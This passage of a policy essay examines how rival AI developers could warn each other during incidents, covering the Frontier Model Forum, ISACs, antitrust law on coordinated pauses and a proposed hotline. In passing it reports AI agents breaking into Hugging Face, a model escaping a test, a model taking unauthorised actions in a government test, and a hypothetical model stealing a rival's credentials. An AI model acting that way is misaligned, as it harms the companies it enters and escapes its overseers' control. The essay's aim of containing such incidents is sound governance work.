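The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes sharing and reporting from incident response, which is the work of containing and recovering from an ongoing incident. The company's own technical, legal and security teams lead the response and may bring in outside lawyers, forensic consultants and, in serious cases, government agencies or industry bodies.

The Forum rightly warns governments not to assume that a company has stopped an intrusion because it has reported it to a regulator. These distinctions are useful, but A's night call to B belongs to more than one category. The call is voluntary and goes from company to company, like information sharing, but it has to happen as fast as incident response. The brief lists "affected parties", which could include B, among the participants in a response, but does not set out how A should reach them.

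Nothing the Forum has published describes an emergency line, an overnight desk or a deadline for answering. The brief recommends that organisations name the staff responsible for responding, test how they escalate problems and get to know relevant outsiders before an emergency. A company that followed this advice would be easier to reach. Members' security staff may also have one another's phone numbers from Forum meetings, which would be a helpful but informal channel.

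Mandatory reporting doesn't fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it has no role in mandatory reporting. California officials said that the intrusion at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the developers and the companies their models broke into.

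The Forum doesn't want sharing information to accidentally trigger a duty to report it. Otherwise, it argues, companies will share less. That is probably true, and it's a good reason to protect an engineer who passes on an early suspicion. But six companies could then discuss a serious failure among themselves without the authorities or the victim knowing. A rule could avoid this by protecting the conversation between companies while still requiring a report, and a warning to the victim, if the incident was serious enough.

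### What banks and local governments have

Other industries have exchanged security warnings for much longer, through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A 1998 directive from President Bill Clinton encouraged companies to create them, and financial firms set up theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. It now has thousands of members around the world. Meserole describes the Forum's channel as a complement to the ISACs and advises policymakers to build on existing channels before creating new ones.

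Some ISACs have staff on duty overnight, which the Forum does not seem to have. MS-ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, runs a security operations centre staffed by analysts around the clock. If a town's computers start contacting a server that criminals are known to use, an analyst can alert the town before its own staff come to work, but can't make the town act. Round-the-clock staffing also needs steady funding. MS-ISAC relied on federal money until 2025, and then began charging its members.

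ISACs and many other security organisations mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels showing how widely recipients may share each message. A British government agency devised it in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual people who received it |
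| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The choice of label can matter in an emergency. If A marked its warning about B's credentials RED because it is so sensitive, the person who received it at B would need A's permission to tell the colleague who can cancel the credentials. AMBER+STRICT would let B share the warning internally but not outside the company. The Forum's published rules cover how a recipient may use information, but not how widely the recipient may circulate it within the company, though the unpublished procedures may do so.

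Some ISACs also let members submit reports anonymously. A bank can describe how criminals got into its systems, and the ISAC's analysts remove anything that identifies the bank before sending the report to other members. This can work well with thousands of members, but in a group of six, each recipient knows that the report came from one of five other companies, and the technical details may well reveal which one. Anonymity would also cause delays in an emergency, because recipients will have questions for the sender, and passing them through the Forum would take time.

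Members of even a well-run exchange may contribute little. ISACs publish little about how many of their members send reports rather than just read them. Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which the US government and companies exchange technical signs of attacks. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 non-federal organisations were receiving data from the service but only six were sending any. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing.

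The service isn't an ISAC, and counting indicators is a crude measure, since one good warning can be more useful than many outdated network addresses. Still, the numbers show how easily members can come to rely on a few contributors. The Forum has an advantage because, in a group of six, the others would soon notice a company that took reports and never sent any. They could complain, but a voluntary agreement gives them few other options.

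### The five questions applied to the Forum

Staff at the six member companies may use the Forum's channel, but other companies cannot count on sending or receiving warnings through it. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. That could eventually include SpaceXAI, but it would still leave out companies such as Hugging Face.

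The agreement is voluntary, and no published rule requires a member to answer another member's message. The Forum has not named a point of contact at each company. It says the exchange brings together the teams who work on the relevant problems. Those teams are a good group to tell about a new jailbreak, but a member may have to find someone else to shut down a server.

The Forum describes its technical system as secure and confidential but does not explain how it authenticates users. Even so, a message sent through a closed system for six known companies should be much more credible than a call from a stranger. As with the Washington–Moscow hotline, the recipient would still have to trust the sending company to control who used its end of the system.

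Members may discuss information in the three categories, for the nine permitted uses. The Forum designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property, so a member's lawyers have already approved some kinds of message, which could save hours. An engineer with an unusual problem might still have to ask the lawyers whether the arrangement covers it.

The public documents describe no fallback if nobody answers. The caller could try the other company's security address or ask a senior executive to phone. The Forum's staff presumably know whom to contact at each member, so they might also help if they were awake and the caller had their number.

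## The 2026 safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and antitrust law

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed creating an organisation to set safety standards for the most powerful models, while their staff were trading security reports through the Frontier Model Forum. The talks started a public argument about how far competitors may legally cooperate on safety. That question also matters in an emergency, because a lawyer who isn't sure whether an engineer may call a rival will probably tell the engineer to wait.

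### How the talks began

The idea became public on July 14, when Demis Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the US brokers' organisation, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face had ended the day before, but nobody had yet traced it to OpenAI's models, so the proposal was not a response to that discovery.

The private talks are harder to date. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports, citing unnamed people, that the three companies had been discussing such a body before September 12, when Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global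 policy chief, said the same day that this work had been under way for several weeks, which probably puts its start in August. He added that the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

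Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

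Sam Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### A standards body without the government

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). By late September they planned to go ahead on their own and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They called the planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

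According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays the same sources, the executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government became further involved.

SAFA would support outside testing before release, certify auditors and turn the companies' earlier safety promises into specific practices. It would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself, and its possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state.

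The reporting rules are the part of the plan closest to a direct channel between companies, but the published accounts do not specify who would receive the reports or how quickly.

### What the talks had produced by December

On September 29, the three companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

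Amodei reported on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had since begun working with embedded evaluators. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI leaders beg* that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. There is no public sign that SAFA has opened, though its founders' target date of early 2027 has not passed.

The three companies have not announced a shared duty desk, a list of emergency contacts or a procedure for warning each other. The public record of the talks therefore leaves all five questions about a channel unanswered, from who may call to what happens if nobody picks up. Members of the working group presumably have each other's numbers by now, but only as an informal channel.

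### Did OpenAI and Anthropic agree to pause?

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its AI training for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, were still on hold.

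OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. Its internal policy required a pause because an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the policy's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company also said the Hugging Face break-in had reinforced the need for better controls, but denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to it.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents, including a British government test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

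Neither Forlini nor Nolan reports any agreement between the companies, and the companies' statements suggest there wasn't one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to "start building tools" for coordinating the pace across laboratories. Anthropic called on the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this, which implies it didn't think one existed.

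The same open letter influenced both OpenAI and Anthropic. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei and Pachocki, had signed it to ask the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and some people in the industry credited it with the pauses. The letter's influence would not make the pauses illegal, because American law generally lets competitors petition the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition.

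The pauses and the talks still look suspicious to some. In September, an antitrust lawsuit based on subscribers' interests accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This is only an allegation, but Lehane's "several weeks" of talks may overlap with the pauses, and a plaintiff's lawyer would ask what the companies discussed in August.

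### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement, so Anthropic may stop training for as long as it likes, even if it hopes OpenAI will do the same. It risks violating the law if the two companies agree to stop together.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or *per se*. The usual examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit how much they produce. A company can't defend such an agreement by showing that the purpose was good or the prices were reasonable.

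Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. They ask whether the agreement harms competition, whether it also benefits competition, and whether the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. If two AI companies agreed to develop a better security test together, courts would probably judge the agreement this way.

An agreed pause is much riskier. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might see it as an agreement to limit output, a classic *per se* violation. The companies could cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. But AI companies already release models without agreeing on launch dates, so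 they would struggle to make the same case.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a good defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and judges can't exempt an industry because it considers competition too dangerous. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic where the possible harm is catastrophic, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that.

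A security warning does not need that defence, because company A can tell company B that B's passwords have leaked without asking B to compete less.

The penalties explain why lawyers are cautious. The Justice Department can prosecute *per se* violations as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years for individuals. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. Informal assurances from a federal official would not prevent either kind of lawsuit.

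### When information becomes evidence

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each postpone a new model by a month. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour alone does not establish an illegal agreement, since companies may react independently to the same problem. But if the two companies' product managers had texted each other the planned release dates the week before, a jury might infer that they had agreed to wait, even if neither had written that.

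Exchanging information can also violate the law without any agreement on prices or dates. Under the rule of reason, courts ask whether the exchange weakens competition. They are more suspicious when a few companies dominate the market, and when the information concerns future plans, identifies particular companies or is unavailable to customers.

Frontier AI has only a few leading companies, so exchanging launch dates, prices or computing budgets would carry antitrust risk. Sharing a list of network addresses used in a recent attack would be less risky, because it reveals little about what either company will charge or release.

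### Withdrawn guidelines and temporary exemptions

Companies used to have more guidance from the government. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They included "safety zones", one of which generally covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024. The withdrawal may matter less for the largest AI companies than for others, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly have exceeded the 20 percent limit, and the zones never covered *per se* violations. But the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse a collaboration, which helped lawyers approve one. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect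 safety work between AI laboratories, Felstead notes.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is more useful for emergencies. Under the Act, exchanging information about cyber threats or defences for security purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws", as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. But the Act does not permit competitors to fix prices or exchange information about future competitive planning, so including a launch date in a security report would not make the date legal to share.

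The Act is also temporary. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it briefly that November. Early in 2026, Congress extended it again, until September 30, 2026. A company that wants to rely on the exemption now needs to check whether Congress has renewed it since then.

If the Act has lapsed, that alone does not make it illegal to warn a competitor. Ordinary antitrust law would apply, as it did before 2015. The Justice Department and the FTC stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, largely because such information tends to be technical. The main problem with a lapse would be legal uncertainty, which can be enough to delay a call.

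Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. In 2000 it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange security information. A letter can take months and does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. The process is too slow to help an engineer during an intrusion, but a letter could reassure companies planning a permanent arrangement.

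### European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. It covers less formal coordination too, and a single exchange about future plans can violate it. A company that only receives a rival's plans can be liable, because EU courts presume that it will use them unless it clearly objects.

EU law is more permissive of joint research. One regulation, quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, recognises that such cooperation can benefit consumers when companies contribute complementary skills. But companies can't use a technical project to slow each other's progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.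 Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement.

In the same case, the Commission told the carmakers that they could standardise the filler opening for the cleaning fluid. AI companies could probably standardise the form of a security warning similarly, but agreeing on how fast to improve their models would look more like the conduct that led to the fines.

### Five messages to a competitor

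The following messages would all be sincere attempts to reduce danger, but their legal risks differ greatly. No court is known to have ruled on such messages between AI developers, so the ratings are estimates based on the general rules.

| Message | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| "Your credentials are in our logs. Please cancel this account." | Very low |
| "This prompt gets past our model's safeguards and probably yours." | Low |
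| "Our unreleased model escaped from a test. Here is how." | Low or moderate, depending on the details |
| "We are stopping our largest training run until October." | Moderate if private |
| "We will delay our release if you do." | Very high |

The message about credentials is the safest because it concerns something that has already happened to the recipient's systems. B would want to cancel the account whatever A was planning, and neither company learns anything useful about the other's products. The 2015 exemption probably covers this message too, while it is in force. The engineer should still leave out anything else in the file, such as a draft of B's price list.

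The warning about a prompt is almost as safe, and members of the Forum already exchange such reports. Each company can test the prompt and decide for itself what to do. The antitrust risk would rise if A added that nobody should release a new model until every company had fixed the problem.

An account of an escape is harder to write. A rival needs to know which flaw the model used and what its activity looks like in a log, but not the model's size, test scores or launch date. Any description of the escape also reveals something about the model's abilities. A can reduce the risk by sending the account to B's security staff and asking them not to pass it to the people who plan B's products.

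The message about stopping a training run describes A's own decision, which A is free to make. But if A privately tells B how long it will stop, B learns when to expect less competition, and the message may look like an invitation to stop too. OpenAI and Anthropic took a safer course by announcing their pauses publicly after the pauses had begun. A could also privately explain the technical danger that made it stop, without mentioning its schedule.

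If B accepts the deal offered in the last message, the two companies will have agreed to limit what they sell. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned the president of Braniff, a competitor, and suggested that Braniff raise its fares by 20 percent, promising to raise his own the next morning. Braniff's president, who was recording the call, replied that they couldn't discuss pricing. They made no agreement, but the Justice Department sued American Airlines for attempted monopolisation, and an appeals court allowed the case to proceed.

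A chief executive who proposed a joint delay over the phone would not be in exactly the same position, because the motive might be safety rather than profit. The recipient should still refuse clearly and call a lawyer, since a vague promise to think about it could later look like agreement.

OpenAI has made a public promise somewhat like the last message in its charter, which commits it to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, and to start helping that rival. Felstead notes that ceasing to compete might count as OpenAI's own decision, but helping would probably require an agreement with the other company.

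The messages that carry the least antitrust risk are also the most useful in the first hour of a break-in. Company A needs company B to cancel a password, not to promise anything about B's products.

### Why an effective pause is legally dangerous

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more elaborate version of the last message. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and any developer whose model failed would stop work on it and notify the others. The others would then pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger.

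Felstead's June article says the legal risk depends on what the companies promise each other. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a company may well keep going when its rivals stop. If they sign a contract to pause together, they can trust each other more, but they also create written evidence of an agreement to limit output. Hiring a common auditor to decide when they must stop is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

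Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

### Do AI companies need a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects defined conduct from liability. In the March article, Felstead bases the argument for one as much on companies' fear of lawsuits as on the likely verdicts. Companies may avoid useful, legal cooperation because they can't be sure how a regulator or court will judge it.

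Felstead's example is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, using only publicly released ones. They may have excluded unreleased models to avoid attracting regulators' attention, but each company also had an obvious commercial reason to hide those models from the other. Anthropic's 2024 request to the US government for guidance on permissible safety coordination, which Felstead's longer paper quotes, is better evidence of legal worry.

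Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the one in the 2015 Act. It could also extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects some joint research from *per se* treatment and triple damages. That law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Meanwhile, the agencies could issue new guidelines and encourage AI companies to request business review letters.

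Lehane and Altman think OpenAI can work on safety with its rivals without waiting for an antitrust exemption. They and Amodei could both be right. Lehane was talking about coordination on safety, much of which is probably legal already, while Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of AI progress, which are much harder to reconcile with the Sherman Act.

Regulators have reacted badly to the request for an exemption. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). The regulations could keep new competitors out, while the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls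 AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat" is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors.

Ferguson may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. As a commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines. Felstead sees some chance that the agency will write new ones.

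The FTC has given companies another reason to be careful about what they write to each other. The day after the White House accord, it began investigating possible harm to consumers by AI laboratories, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). This investigation is separate from antitrust, but a frank message to a rival about an escaped model could interest those investigators too.

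### Who benefits from a slower race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. A company in the lead might gain from a slowdown even if it sincerely fears the technology. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they think there is a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

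The critics have some historical support. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies had presented the programme as a way to clean the air faster, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. The case suggests that cooperation between companies may not serve its stated public purpose.

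Some people in the industry also fear that SAFA could become a barrier for competitors, especially developers of open models, according to 李. The three founders would have a large say in which models need testing and who may test them. A large company can afford audits more easily than a start-up, even under identical rules.

Amodei's November essay emphasized legislation more. VandeHei and Allen report that its proposals include a 60-to-90-day delay before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Such a law would largely solve the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. But David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture," saying that small companies could not afford to comply.

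These objections are strong against an agreed slowdown and reasonable against standards written by three large companies. They are weak against emergency warnings, which don't raise a start-up's costs or delay anyone's product. The large companies could still gain an unfair advantage if they warned only each other about attacks, so it would be better if they warned anyone in danger, whatever their size.

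Company A can also prepare to warn B before this dispute ends. Its lawyers could approve the message about credentials in advance, as a short form with blanks for the account name and the time. The engineer who finds the file at 2 a.m. could then send the warning without waking them.

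## What a formal hotline between AI developers would require

The channels between rivals differ most in whether anyone has to answer.

| Channel | Who may call | Who must answer | How the receiver checks the caller | What may be said | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Heads of government | Duty staff must deliver the message; the leader may stay silent | Matching secret keys | Anything | Spare circuit, then ambassadors |
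| US–China defence line | Defence officials, by request | Nobody; either side may decline | Dedicated equipment | No published limits | Embassies, public statements |
| India–Pakistan army line | Directors of military operations and their staff | The other director's office, by custom | Dedicated line, familiar voices | Ceasefires, complaints, returns of people | Other governments |
| US–Russian line in Syria | Duty officers | Duty officers; the terms are secret | Familiar voices; the rest is unpublished | Flight safety, warnings of strikes | Nothing published |
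| Executives' phones | Anyone with the number | Nobody | Voice and habits | Whatever the caller will risk | Another acquaintance |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | No known rule | No known duty | Unpublished | Stolen credentials, server names | Each company acts alone |
| Frontier Model Forum | Staff of six members | Nobody; sharing is voluntary | Closed system, method unpublished | Three kinds of information, for nine uses | Nothing published |

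Only the Washington–Moscow agreement contains a published duty to deliver an urgent message. The US–China defence line is especially weak in this respect because a call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the think tank IAPS.

### Where the comparison with states holds and where it breaks

Like the superpowers, AI developers are rivals who can suffer from each other's accidents, and they may have little time to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's models took about a day to get from 14 working credentials to Hugging Face's internal data. The first signs of trouble, such as a strange login, are also ambiguous.

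Two governments need only one line, but if every pair of companies kept its own, six companies would need 15 lines and 20 would need 190 (*n* companies form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs). Developers would therefore need a shared directory and a common procedure.

Unlike Kennedy and Khrushchev, an AI company has a government above it, which can investigate it, restrict what it tells foreigners or ask it to keep quiet during a police investigation. A company that warns a competitor by describing its escaped model also gives away commercial secrets. A judge can order a company to produce its hotline messages, which no court could make the Kremlin do.

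A company hotline could also be stronger than a government one because courts could enforce it. Nobody could sue China for not answering a hotline call, but companies can sign a contract that requires them to answer and penalizes them if they don't.

### Who would be on duty

Published proposals cover parts of a possible design, including duty rosters, drills, triggers and a standard form, but most of these proposals concern governments or a central body. The time limits, authentication and order of backup routes suggested here are inferences from the earlier cases and ordinary security practice.

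Each company would need someone on duty at all hours who can receive a warning and act on it. Some companies already have much of this. In late 2025 OpenAI described on-call rotations to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported a round-the-clock duty roster, a named incident commander and at least one live drill in the previous year. Both accounts are self-reported, and the arrangements are for each company's own emergencies, so a rival would still need to know which number to call.

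Any engineer should be able to start a warning through the company's own desk without first persuading a manager. A government precedent is CRITIC, which has carried urgent security warnings from American agencies to top officials, including the president, since 1959. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes an adapted version for dangerous AI capabilities, which government contractors could use too. That proposal is for a single national project, but competing companies also need to get a night-shift engineer's message past several layers of management.

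Each desk would have an executive on call. Before any crisis, the executive would sign a list of actions the duty officer may take alone, such as suspending an account or stopping a test, and would take the call when more drastic action was needed. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for a government-run warning system, similarly assigns responsibility for the response before an incident occurs.

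The desks would also need a short list of events that always justify a call. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tries them on ten cases. Under these criteria, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), help with a biological or similar weapon, and a developer's loss of control over its model all lead to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox.

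A list of reasons for companies to call could be more modest, and the one given here is an inference. A member would call if it found another company's credentials, learned that its own model had entered another company's systems, or saw an attack that the other company could still stop. No list will cover every incident. The criteria of Gomez and colleagues excluded three of the ten cases, including an alleged ricin plot that they classed as a near miss.

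### Checking who is calling

Software can imitate a voice, and an intruder may control a company's email, so the hotline shouldn't rely on either. Each desk could use a hardware key, a small device that stores a secret number that never leaves it. The device produces a signature from the secret number and the text of a warning. The receiving desk checks the signature with a matching public number, which the companies exchanged in person beforehand. The check fails if someone has altered a word or signed with a different device.

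The sender would encrypt the warning with the receiver's public key, so an intruder watching the traffic could see that a message had passed but could not read it. The hotline machines should run outside each company's normal network, with separate logins, because that network may be under attack.

A valid signature proves only that the sender had the device and could unlock it, and the sender might be a thief or a disloyal employee. So before doing anything very disruptive, the receiver would call back on a number from the shared directory and ask a second officer to confirm the request.

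If the main system failed, the caller would phone the other desk over a different network and read out a one-time code from a sealed paper list. Both desks would hold copies, much as both ends of the 1963 hotline held matching tapes. If that also failed, the caller would try the other company's executive on call, then its chief executive, and finally the organisation that runs the line.

### A short form and a deadline

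The first message should fit on a phone screen. It might have seven lines:

1. Which of your accounts, systems or data are in danger
2. What we saw, and when
3. How sure we are, and what we don't know
4. What we ask you to do
5. What you can check in your own records
6. Who may see this message
7. Whom to call back

The closest published template for a hotline message is the serious incident report in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models. A company's first report includes the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, while the root cause analysis can come later. A hotline message should leave out even more, because the sender may know little beyond an account name.

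The fifth line is not in the Code, but it may be the most useful one for companies that distrust each other. It would also reduce what the Frontier Model Forum calls noise, information that arrives without context or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions.

The receiving desk would acknowledge the message within 15 minutes and give a first real answer within an hour, even if only to say that it was still investigating. These figures are guesses that drills might prove wrong. Whoever is on duty should take the message, to avoid a repeat of the 27-minute wait in Syria.

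*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) would have companies commit to specific actions, not just a prompt answer. A public authority would keep a registry in which developers, cloud providers and others file if-then plans, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company might post a bond and lose it if the trigger occurred and it did nothing. A hotline member could file a plan to suspend, within 30 minutes, any account named in a signed warning. Callers would then know what response to expect, which a friendship between chief executives cannot guarantee.

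### Drills, logs and the government's copy

The desks would exchange a test message every day and hold unannounced drills several times a year, including at night and on weekends. The chipmaker Nvidia's safety framework also calls for regular drills. In severe cases the company would notify other developers through its security bulletin, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Although a bulletin works well for announcing a flaw that many companies share, it is a poor way to tell a single company that its password has leaked.

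Both desks would record the time, sender and text of every message in a log that nobody could edit later. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must keep their incident records for at least five years, which seems a reasonable period for a hotline too.

Developers would warn each other directly and send the government a copy. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* has "finders", such as a developer's test team, report to a government coordinator who brings in the "defenders". That order makes sense for a danger to the general public, but it would delay a warning about a leaked password from reaching the only people who can cancel it. One possible rule would require developers to warn the company in danger at once, and to tell a designated agency within 24 hours if the incident involved a crime, a foreign company or a model acting outside its permissions.

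### Stolen credentials, hour by hour

In this hypothetical incident, companies A and B have both joined the hotline, and at 2 a.m. an engineer at company A again finds a file containing credentials for company B's systems.

The engineer calls A's duty desk. The officer does not try the password. A colleague copies the file and the machine's logs while the officer fills in the form. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, reserves the first six hours for preserving evidence before anyone interprets it. That is sensible for the evidence, but six hours is far too long to delay the warning, and A can preserve the evidence and send the warning at the same time.

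At 2:15 A's officer sends B a signed message naming the account, giving the time the file appeared and asking B to suspend the account. The officer adds that A doesn't know whether anyone has used the credentials, and leaves out the password because B doesn't need it.

The officer at B's desk acknowledges the message at 2:22, checks the signature, sees that the account can install software on B's servers, and suspends it at 2:30 without waking anybody. The suspension causes an overnight update to fail, and an annoyed engineer at B asks why.

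By 3:00, B has searched its records and found a login to the account at 12:10 a.m. from one of A's network addresses. B's officer reports this over the line. A had thought it was reporting somebody else's theft, but it may itself be the source.

In the second hour, A's staff discover that one of their models was taking a hacking test on the same machine. The duty officer stops the test and wakes the executive on call, who wakes a lawyer. At 3:40 A tells B that A's model may be responsible but that this is not yet confirmed. B's executive approves taking the affected servers offline, a more expensive step.

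From the third hour to the sixth, engineers at the two companies compare addresses and times. Company A also finds a password for a small cloud company that has never heard of the hotline. The hotline's operator phones the number on that company's website, gets a recording, and reaches the founder through a customer at 6:30.

At 8:00 the two chief executives speak for ten minutes about who will tell the public, and leave the technical exchange to the desks. A informs the designated agency that afternoon, well within 24 hours. If the trail had led abroad, Xiyue would have wanted an established technical channel in use before anyone publicly attributed the incident.

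If B's desk had not answered by 2:30, A's officer would have tried the backup number, then B's executive on call at 2:40, and B's chief executive and the organisation running the line at 3:00. If no one had answered, A might have taken days to suspect its own model, because B had the record of the midnight login.

### When to act on an unproven warning

B suspended the account before it knew whether the warning was true. That is the right decision whenever

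*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the warning is true, *L* is the loss that acting would avoid and *C* is the cost of acting. Put another way, B should act when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. A farmer who hears a frost warning and has to decide whether to cover the crop faces the same choice.

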